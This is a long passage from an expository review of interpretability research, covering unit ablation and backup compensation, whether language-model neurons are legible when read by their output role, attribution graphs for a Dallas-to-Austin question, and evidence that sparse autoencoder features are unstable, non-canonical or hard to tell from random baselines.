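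In language models, a backup component may start working only after another is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer causes another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied between texts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

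But backups don't explain every small effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also found units that seemed not to matter. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) report that interpretable units are relatively independent of the others in their layer, yet not critical to how well the network generalises. If so, an interpretable unit may have no close copy in the same layer to take over. Later layers could still compensate, however, and overall performance can hide the loss of a single class, as the bed unit showed.

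To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to remove units in combination. Suppose units A and B both output 1 for dogs, and a later unit fires if their sum is above 0.5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the later unit still fires, but removing both stops it from firing. If only B affected the later unit, removing B alone would be enough. The full experiment therefore removes A alone, B alone, and both together. It should also remove A along with unrelated units, since a network may tolerate a little damage of any kind and fail under more. If the network got worse at recognizing dogs specifically, and only when both A and B were removed, that would suggest the two units back each other up.

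Researchers can also remove both A and B, then restore only A. If dog recognition fails and then returns, A can support it without B. Another test is to force A on for pictures without dogs, as Bau and colleagues did with the door units. If the network doesn't use a unit, setting it to any value in its normal range should have no effect.

Researchers need a different test for compensation. Units in the same layer of an image classifier work in parallel, so B can't react to the loss of A, but later layers can. Researchers can hold the layer they suspect of compensating at the values it had before the removal. If the output then gets worse, A was contributing all along. It also helps to record what happens to later units as well as the final answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks under a rolling boulder and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the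 hiker, who would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a unit can change what later units do without changing the answer.

Without such experiments, researchers can explain away any failed prediction by saying that another unit must be backing up the first. Where that explanation is right, it supports the assumption that the unit has a role, but undermines the assumption that the feature is located in a single unit. For example, if five units can each enable the network to recognise dogs, none of them is idle, but the network doesn't keep its dog feature in one unit.

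## Whether neurons become legible when read by their role in the computation

Researchers have usually named a neuron after the inputs that activate it, and only sometimes checked what it does. In 2026, several groups argued that this is a large part of why the neurons of language models look unreadable. A neuron may fire on a confusing mixture of texts and still have the same simple effect every time.

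Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. But in both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

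### What a neuron adds to the stream

The last step of an MLP layer, called the down projection, shrinks its long list of activations back to the length of the residual stream. Each neuron has its own fixed vector w in this step, and the layer adds the neuron's activation times w to the stream. For example, an activation of 2 adds 2w. A neuron can therefore only move the stream along a single line, however varied the inputs that activate it.

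In most recent models, a neuron can add either a positive or a negative multiple of w because its activation is the product of a gate, which has passed through the nonlinearity, and a second weighted sum, which can have either sign. If the gate is open and the second sum is negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. Adding w and adding −w can make quite different words more likely, so researchers often study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles; the John neuron has its effect at the negative pole.

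Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect what the model goes on to output, averaged over many positions in many texts. This gives a list of the words that each vector makes more likely.

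When Shone and Dunlap read neurons by their role in the computation, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested whether the same vector changes meaning between early and later layers, which would force researchers to work out meanings separately for every layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

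The lens may make neurons look easier to understand than they are. mischief (2026) notes in *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to such tools, that a lens usually outputs a distribution over tokens. It will therefore return words for any vector, even one whose role has little to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and they think these sit on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". If a neuron were part of that automatic processing, for example by counting open brackets, its reading might have nothing to do with its role. The readings are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions corrupt the average, and they describe a newer version of the lens that mostly discards them.

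Labeling a neuron by its output also changes what the label describes. The John neuron is polysemantic as a detector, but its output has a single function, which is to promote "John". A label based on that function better explains the model's answer, though not how the model identified John as the author of the fourth Gospel.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

Reading neurons individually is practical only if a manageable number of them matter to a given behaviour, and many researchers believed that circuits made of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should rate "does" above "do", and the score is the gap between the two ratings.

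Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution to this gap, kept the top few and fixed all the others at their average activation. They call the share of the score that survives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the fully averaged model scores 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They then did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the rest alone. For a good circuit, the same fraction should now be close to 0. This second test can reveal backups, because the fraction would stay high if neurons outside the circuit could do the same job.

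Earlier comparisons had used an MLP layer's outputs after the down projection, where each value mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that projection, where the axes form a privileged basis. This was one of two changes that made the circuits small, and it shrank them by a factor of about 100.

They also changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution. Removing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers usually take the change in a neuron's activation between the sentence and a partner whose subject has the opposite number ("The athletes that the managers like"), and multiply it by the score's sensitivity to that neuron. This estimate can be inaccurate because sensitivity varies between the two activations in a nonlinear network. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity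 over several points between them, but it takes a lot of computation and tends to be noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which freezes part of each nonlinear step at its value for the input sentence. Llama's nonlinearity, for example, multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The output's true sensitivity to x is 1.09 there, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18, which overstates the output. With σ frozen, the sensitivity is 0.88, and multiplying by 2 gives exactly 1.76. RelP needs only one pass back through the network, while integrated gradients took ten. Arora and colleagues used the frozen version only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

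With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 that the model computes for each token. Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the learned dictionaries that many researchers use in place of neurons, were no sparser. The test sentences were not used to choose the circuits.

A small circuit isn't necessarily legible, since all 200 neurons could be individually meaningless. The evidence about meaning comes from a different task, in which the model is given a city, such as Dallas, and has to name the capital of that city's state. The method identified 257 neurons for the question about Dallas. Arora and colleagues selected 23 by hand whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then scaled each group's activations up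 or down. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested, but scaling the "state" group did not change it.

They also tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. Changing only that neuron's strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in a majority of cases. For single neurons in language models, this is about the clearest support so far for the assumption about role, because the neuron was labeled before the intervention, the intervention had a specific expected result, and that result recurred across many inputs.

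But that is one neuron, and Arora and colleagues chose it because its estimated effect was the largest in its group. The 23 labelled neurons make up only 9% of the circuit, and they concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A small independent test points to the same selection effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, which describes a 20-hour project on the model Gemma-2-2B, reports stable roles, such as tracking an entity, among neurons with a large causal effect, but these patterns were not visible across the whole population of neurons.

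### Dropping the weak activations

Neurons look much messier when one includes their weak activations, but researchers can reasonably ignore these if they contribute little. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire tested how much weak activations contribute in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP layer into many small ones and uses only a few of them for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these layers on every run, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. A neuron exerted most of its influence when its activation was above the 97th percentile of its range or, for the negative pole, below the 3rd.

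This seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that weaker activations account for most of a channel's effect in ResNet-50. But they added up the changes regardless of whether each helped or hurt, while Tigges and colleagues measured the net result of removing all the weak activations together, where many small effects could cancel out. A language model's neurons may also be more selective than an image classifier's.

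It is harder to judge whether 2.9% is small. Bushnaq (2024) argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that substituting an SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. He also suspects that one could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its output much, because the remaining 5% might be enough for the most common predictions. This is a conjecture, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and some skill matters for one token in 500. If the loss on those tokens tripled from 2 to 6, the average would rise by only 4/500 = 0.008, or 0.4%. A rise of 2.9% could include several such failures. The damage was similarly hard to see in average accuracy when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit.

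Weak activations might also carry a different kind of feature. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post about an earlier attempt to make neurons more readable by changing the nonlinearity, describes a hypothesis with two tiers of features. Features that line up with neurons dominate whenever any are present, and the others have a large effect only when none are. In such a network, anyone who studied only strong activations would find clean neurons and miss the second tier. Nobody has shown that Qwen works this way, and the small rise in loss limits how much a second tier could matter on typical text, though it is weaker evidence about unusual text.

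### How many jobs a neuron has

In 2023, interpreting language-model neurons looked nearly hopeless. Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. OpenAI's project to describe neurons with GPT-4 found about 1.7% interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, has reversed his view. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

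These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or three. The audit's tool also misjudged this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, so it counted some cases as unrelated even though the next word was "boat". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying too heavily on any single score. The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects different models, better tools and a different standard, in unknown proportions.

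Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tried to make the count depend less on someone's sense of which topics belong together. For each text that strongly activates a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped texts with similar connections into what they call modes. Two topics that look unrelated would fall into one mode if the model handled them through the same connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more causally important than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

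This improves on looking at top examples because the grouping depends on what the network does. Someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one group, though. A random direction in the same layer might also sort into a few modes, just as random directions in BERT produced convincing top sentences. The study includes random-direction baselines for this reason, but its headline results describe only neurons, so those results alone can't show that neurons are special.

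Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself". Superposition instead explains mixtures as unrelated features that the network puts together because they seldom occur at the same time.

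The danger is that a chain of associations can connect almost anything, and an ingenious person could probably invent one between cats and cars. Researchers can test whether each offshoot grew out of the previous one by saving copies of the network during training. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A good control would be to show other people both real and random mixtures of texts and see whether they can tell which came from a neuron.

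### The car circuit, read again

The essay most directly challenges the example that introduced many researchers to superposition. Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had described a car unit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its feature over several dog units in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later units to recover.

To recover the car signal, a later unit would have to combine the dog units in the right proportions. Suppose one unit carries "dog A plus car" and another carries "dog B plus car". A later unit that added them and responded only when the total was high would respond mainly to cars, because dog A and dog B seldom appear together. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses the combination. Each of the supposed dog units just uses car-like shapes in its own computation, which he regards as ordinary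 generalisation. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

If he is right, the example fails the role test, because the car information was present in those units but the network never used it as a stored car feature. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Cammarata also now thinks that the famous unit that responds to cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. In 2020, Olah and colleagues said that the unit was not responding to any subtle feature shared by cats and cars. His proposal is easy to test with drawings of a V that contain neither a cat nor a car, and with images of cats and cars that lack the V.

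Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99 to 100% were in the new one. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented coarser concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several. The toy models of superposition suggest that smaller networks would instead have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

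That is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't the main problem in InceptionV1, although "easily interpretable" is his own judgement. It doesn't show what happens in other networks, because how well features line up with units seems to depend on the design, as with batch normalisation in AlexNet. Arora and colleagues suspect that recent language model designs improve this alignment, since gated neurons may let a layer hold more features while staying sparse, and mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity directly. The assumption that features are located in individual neurons may therefore have become more accurate as architectures changed.

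Even if superposition were ruled out, recursive generalisation also wouldn't be the only alternative. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others, including nonlinear representations and a network that composes its representations without having features at all. That last possibility would contradict the assumption that features exist, even if the neurons looked legible.

### One job per neuron, many neurons per job

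Shone and Dunlap agree with critics who have often said that language models spread facts over many neurons, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so they describe facts as distributed and still readable. For the question about Dallas, some neurons would contribute "Texas", others "capital" and others "Austin", which is roughly what Arora and colleagues found.

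The assumption about location combines two claims, that each neuron has one job and that each job is done by one neuron. Either can be true without the other. The 2026 results support the first claim, at least for strong activations in the models studied. They contradict the second, since even choosing between "does" and "do" takes about 200 neurons.

The distinction affects what a label can explain. If most neurons have one job, a researcher who finds that a particular neuron affected an answer can say something true about why the model gave it. If a job is spread over 200 neurons, the researcher can't infer from one inactive neuron that the model lacks a concept, or assume that removing one neuron removes the concept. According to the same news summary, Cammarata accepts that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. A combination might also be easier to read than its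 members, as Dey and colleagues found when they compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet. Arora and colleagues matched SAEs on circuit size, but that doesn't show whether combinations are easier to read than individual neurons.

The evidence that distinct features exist is more indirect. If the network computed with such features, one would expect small circuits and a few modes per neuron. But a method that sorts activity into groups will return groups even when the underlying variation is continuous, so finding modes doesn't prove that the features are distinct.

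### Predicting a neuron and understanding it

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a language model was 95% accurate at telling passages in which the neuron fires from random text. It could simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the damage that removing the neuron causes. And it could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

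The 95% is less demanding than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge errs 5% of the time in either direction. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so about 2% of its positive answers would be right. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

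The 73% is a share of the damage that could be restored, which may be less than the total. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and a perfect simulation could restore 8, the description would recover about 5.8. This test is still much more informative than detection, because it checks the strength of each activation and measures the consequences inside the model. Writing new text helps to separate labels that fit the existing examples equally well. For example, "Colorado" and "ski resorts in the Rockies" will often lead to different predictions about a passage written specially for one of them.

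In all of these tests, language models both write the descriptions and use them to make predictions, with no people involved. The models may share associations, from similar training text, that a human reader wouldn't pick up from the description alone. If so, a good score would show only that the description carries information about the neuron, not that a person can understand the feature. Researchers could easily check this by giving people the same descriptions and asking them to make the same predictions.

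People can also predict something without understanding it. Someone with a tide table can say when high water will come every day this year without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. Someone who understands a neuron in the sense that the assumption about access requires should also be able to say what would change if the neuron or its inputs were different. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Anyone who reads the question about Dallas will expect the answer "Austin", so a description that predicts only this adds nothing. Arora and colleagues' experiment passes the test on a small scale, because nobody could tell from the prompt that turning down one particular neuron would change the answer to "Texas".

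The main complaint from testingthewaters is that both Goodfire pieces draw conclusions from particular collections of documents, while interpretability matters most when a model meets something unfamiliar. The writer would like to see results for patterns a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to break a model's safeguards. A neuron could play one role on ordinary web pages and another on any of these. Bolukbasi and colleagues found such changes in BERT between Quora questions and Wikipedia, although they studied the residual stream.

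In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for tasks that go beyond ordinary text. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models through extra training. This last result is the most relevant to access, because the auditor had to use the neurons to find something that reading ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal. The weaker detection scores suggest that the descriptions capture a useful part, but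 not all, of what a model represents about harm.

Several prominent researchers think the larger claims go beyond this evidence. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, as the news summary recounts, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Nanda also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

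Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Someone could know what each neuron does and what it connects to, and still be unable to explain why the network behaves as it does. The 2026 work makes a good case that people can understand the main role of many individual neurons. The next step would be to explain how all 257 neurons work together on the Dallas question, a one-sentence puzzle with a known answer, but Arora and colleagues could give a readable account of only 23.

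## Whether learned features and circuits drop the assumption or move it

Most researchers who accepted the objection to neurons still wanted to explain networks part by part, so they looked for better parts. If a network represents "Texas" along a direction that runs across thousands of neurons, researchers can try to find that direction and interpret it instead of any single neuron. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call neurons the natural building blocks for a circuit but say that their mixed meanings had become a major obstacle, especially in language models. They instead build circuits from learned features, a large dictionary of directions that a second network has learned.

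Researchers switched from neurons to learned features partly to get smaller circuits, though neuron circuits have since turned out to be about as small. The switch also seems to answer the objection directly, because the researcher no longer assumes that a feature sits in one neuron. But someone who labels a dictionary item "Texas" still assumes that the network uses something that matches the item, and that no other item contains part of "Texas".

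### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activity x as a sum of a few dictionary items. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, computes one number for each item by taking a weighted sum of the layer's activity, adding a constant and applying a nonlinearity σ, such as ReLU. An item is active if its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each item's number by that item's direction, then adds the results and a constant to get the reconstruction x̂. The dictionary usually has many more items than the layer has entries. Leask and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries with up to 98,304 items for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries.

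In the simplest version, training minimises

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. With so many items available, an SAE could make this error tiny without finding anything of interest, so the right-hand term penalizes every activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions, so these SAEs fix the length of each direction at 1. Some versions add a third term that revives items that have stopped firing. Another type, called TopK, has no activation penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input.

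This objective rewards a compact description of one layer's activity. It includes no term for meaning or for what later layers do with that activity. Researchers hope that the most compact description uses the network's own features, which is reasonable if the superposition hypothesis is right and the activity is a sum of a few directions. They then label each item much as they label neurons, by looking at the texts that activate it.

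### Tracing the capital of Texas

An SAE describes the activity at one point in a network, but a circuit also has to show how items at one point affect items further on, and the MLP neurons lie in between. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use transcoders, which take the input of an MLP layer and predict its output through a few active items, so they can replace the layer's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each item reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The training objective again combines an error term with a penalty on activity.

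Substituting these items for all the MLP neurons gives an imperfect copy of the model, called a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the replacement's errors on that prompt and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though possibly by a different mechanism.

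With attention fixed, one item's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. If item A has activation 2 and its weight to item B is 0.6, A contributes 1.2 to B, and B fires if the contributions it receives add up to more than its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting map of items and contributions an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the items and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but often still leaves hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections.

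In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a dictionary of 30 million items. They gave the model the Dallas question as an unfinished statement, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

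In the graph, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", while features for "capital" promote features that lead the model to name a capital. Both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". The researchers conclude that the model reasons in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

The researchers checked this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" items weakened the "Texas" items but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the items for naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" items with the "California" items from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

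Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so the results could have contradicted those labels and groups. Some effects on other items agree with the graph automatically because of how the interventions work, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

The cross-layer design also adds a risk, because an early item can write directly to late layers and training penalizes one active item less than a chain of two. Training could therefore produce a dictionary that jumps from "Dallas" to "Austin" where the network itself goes through "Texas", so a shortcut in the graph may exist only in the replacement model. The California swap is good evidence that the network did use the middle step on this prompt.

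Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. The graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, and nobody can interpret the added errors. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

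This improves on labelling neurons because "Texas" doesn't need its own neuron and the experiments test its role. But the dictionary has no single item for "Texas". Each box in the simplified diagram is a group of items that the researchers put together by hand because they seemed related.

### Six items or nine

Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique (there is no equally good alternative set), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). If SAEs found canonical parts, the assumption about location would hold for dictionary items even though it fails for neurons.

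The objective gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own direction, and every input shows one coloured shape. A dictionary with six items can describe any input by activating two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine items can have an item for each combination, so a blue square activates only "blue square".

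Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the one with nine items has a lower sparsity penalty. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has length 1, the smaller dictionary represents a blue square with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The larger one uses a single activation of √2 along the combined direction, scaled to length 1, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

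The nine labels would all be accurate, since the "blue square" item, for example, would fire only for blue squares, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network handles blue. Switching off the "blue square" item would leave blue circles and blue triangles unaffected, and a later neuron that responds to anything blue would appear to combine three unrelated inputs. The larger dictionary might also have no item for a combination missing from its training data, while the smaller one could already describe it.

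Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries contain such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a first one, which had 49,152 items and was trained on GPT-2 Small. The second SAE had only 2,304 items and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It split an "Albert Einstein" item into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an item's smaller parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for about 55% of the variation in the directions, so many items may contain something the breakdown misses.

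Small dictionaries have the opposite problem of leaving information out. Leask and colleagues moved single items from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768 and measured the reconstruction error. The error generally rose when an item duplicated something already there, because the smaller dictionary then counted it twice. Other items, including one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart, lowered the error because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Enlarging a dictionary adds what was missing, but it also combines and subdivides what was already there, so they doubt that any single size gives the right set. They studied only two language models and remain unsure whether canonical parts exist.

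### Features that split and features with holes

In feature splitting, a broad item in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, an item for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into items for letters, for digits and for encoded text. Splitting is harmless if each narrower item matches a distinction the network makes, and it may only show that people can describe the same feature in more or less detail.

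Absorption is a worse problem. Suppose a dictionary has an item for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Training penalizes activating both for "lion" more than activating one, so it may build the starting letter into the "lion" item and leave the general item inactive for that word. The general item then appears to detect words that start with L but arbitrarily misses "lion". Someone who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the network hadn't represented the word's first letter.

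*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B. One item fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own item. Each item seems to have a clear meaning, and the problem only appears when someone compares the two.

Two items can also fire in different contexts but have much the same effect on the model's output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports such a pair in a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M. One item fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When the researchers added each item's direction to the model's activity on 18 other prompts, both usually made the same word, "aim", more likely. Labels based on what activates these items would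 make them sound like two features, despite their similar effects.

Zhang and Wang suspect that such duplication is common among the items that matter most. Across more than 600 SAEs, they ranked items by their average share of the total activation. In a typical SAE, items in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active item. Their labels were also less useful for predicting how three texts would rank by how strongly they activate an item. A language model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference between the two groups is small, but an attribution graph relies heavily on strongly active items.

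### Training the dictionary twice

If a dictionary lists the features that a network uses, training a second dictionary on the same network should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They paired the items from two runs as closely as possible and counted an item as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

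For one layer of Pythia-160M, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 items. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, they shared only 30%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of items appeared in only one run. Runs agreed less when the dictionaries were larger and more when training was longer. ReLU SAEs trained with an activation penalty were more stable than the TopK SAEs behind the headline figures.

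Many of the unshared items had good labels. One run produced an item that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest item in the other run responded to something unrelated. Anyone who trained only one dictionary would miss many items that people can understand.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the disagreement look less damaging. They found that the stable items carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next word. The unstable items have little effect individually, and many respond to rare details of spelling or form. Groups of unstable items can still reflect structure that is present in every run. Suppose a network uses a plane within its activity. The items from one run might be two perpendicular lines in that plane, and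 those from another run might be the same lines turned by 30 degrees. No item in one run would exactly match an item in the other, but both pairs would define the same plane. In such a case, the individual items are arbitrary and the plane is the thing to interpret.

Neurons have the advantage that everyone who studies a given network studies the same ones, however hard they are to interpret. Two people who each train a dictionary of features for that network may end up with different features to interpret.

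### Random networks and random dictionaries

Untrained networks can serve as a control for dictionaries, as they did for neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 items from each SAE, then used the labels to pick out the tokens that activated each item. In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

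The test can give low scores. When the researchers fed a trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared, the labels did little better than chance. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears and passes some of that information along. An SAE can therefore easily find an item that fires on "lion", and a label saying so will be correct, but it reflects structure that was already in the language before the network processed it.

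In the random networks, however, most items responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The result undermines the practice of treating a good average score for the labels as evidence that SAEs find what a network has learned, but Heap and colleagues explicitly deny that it shows SAEs fail to do so.

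A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe activity quite well in terms of the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activity whose true features were known. It packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of dictionary items and the right level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered three out of 3,200.

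Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions on real language models. In one version, training could adjust each item's direction but had to keep its cosine similarity with a random starting direction at 0.8 or more. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 for label quality, compared with 0.87 for the partly random ones. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, and 0.72 and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

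That restriction still left these dictionaries room to learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that starting point, and in thousands of dimensions 0.6 is far above chance. Even so, the comparison shows that the usual scores can't be used to distinguish a dictionary that has found the network's features from one that has stayed close to its random starting point.

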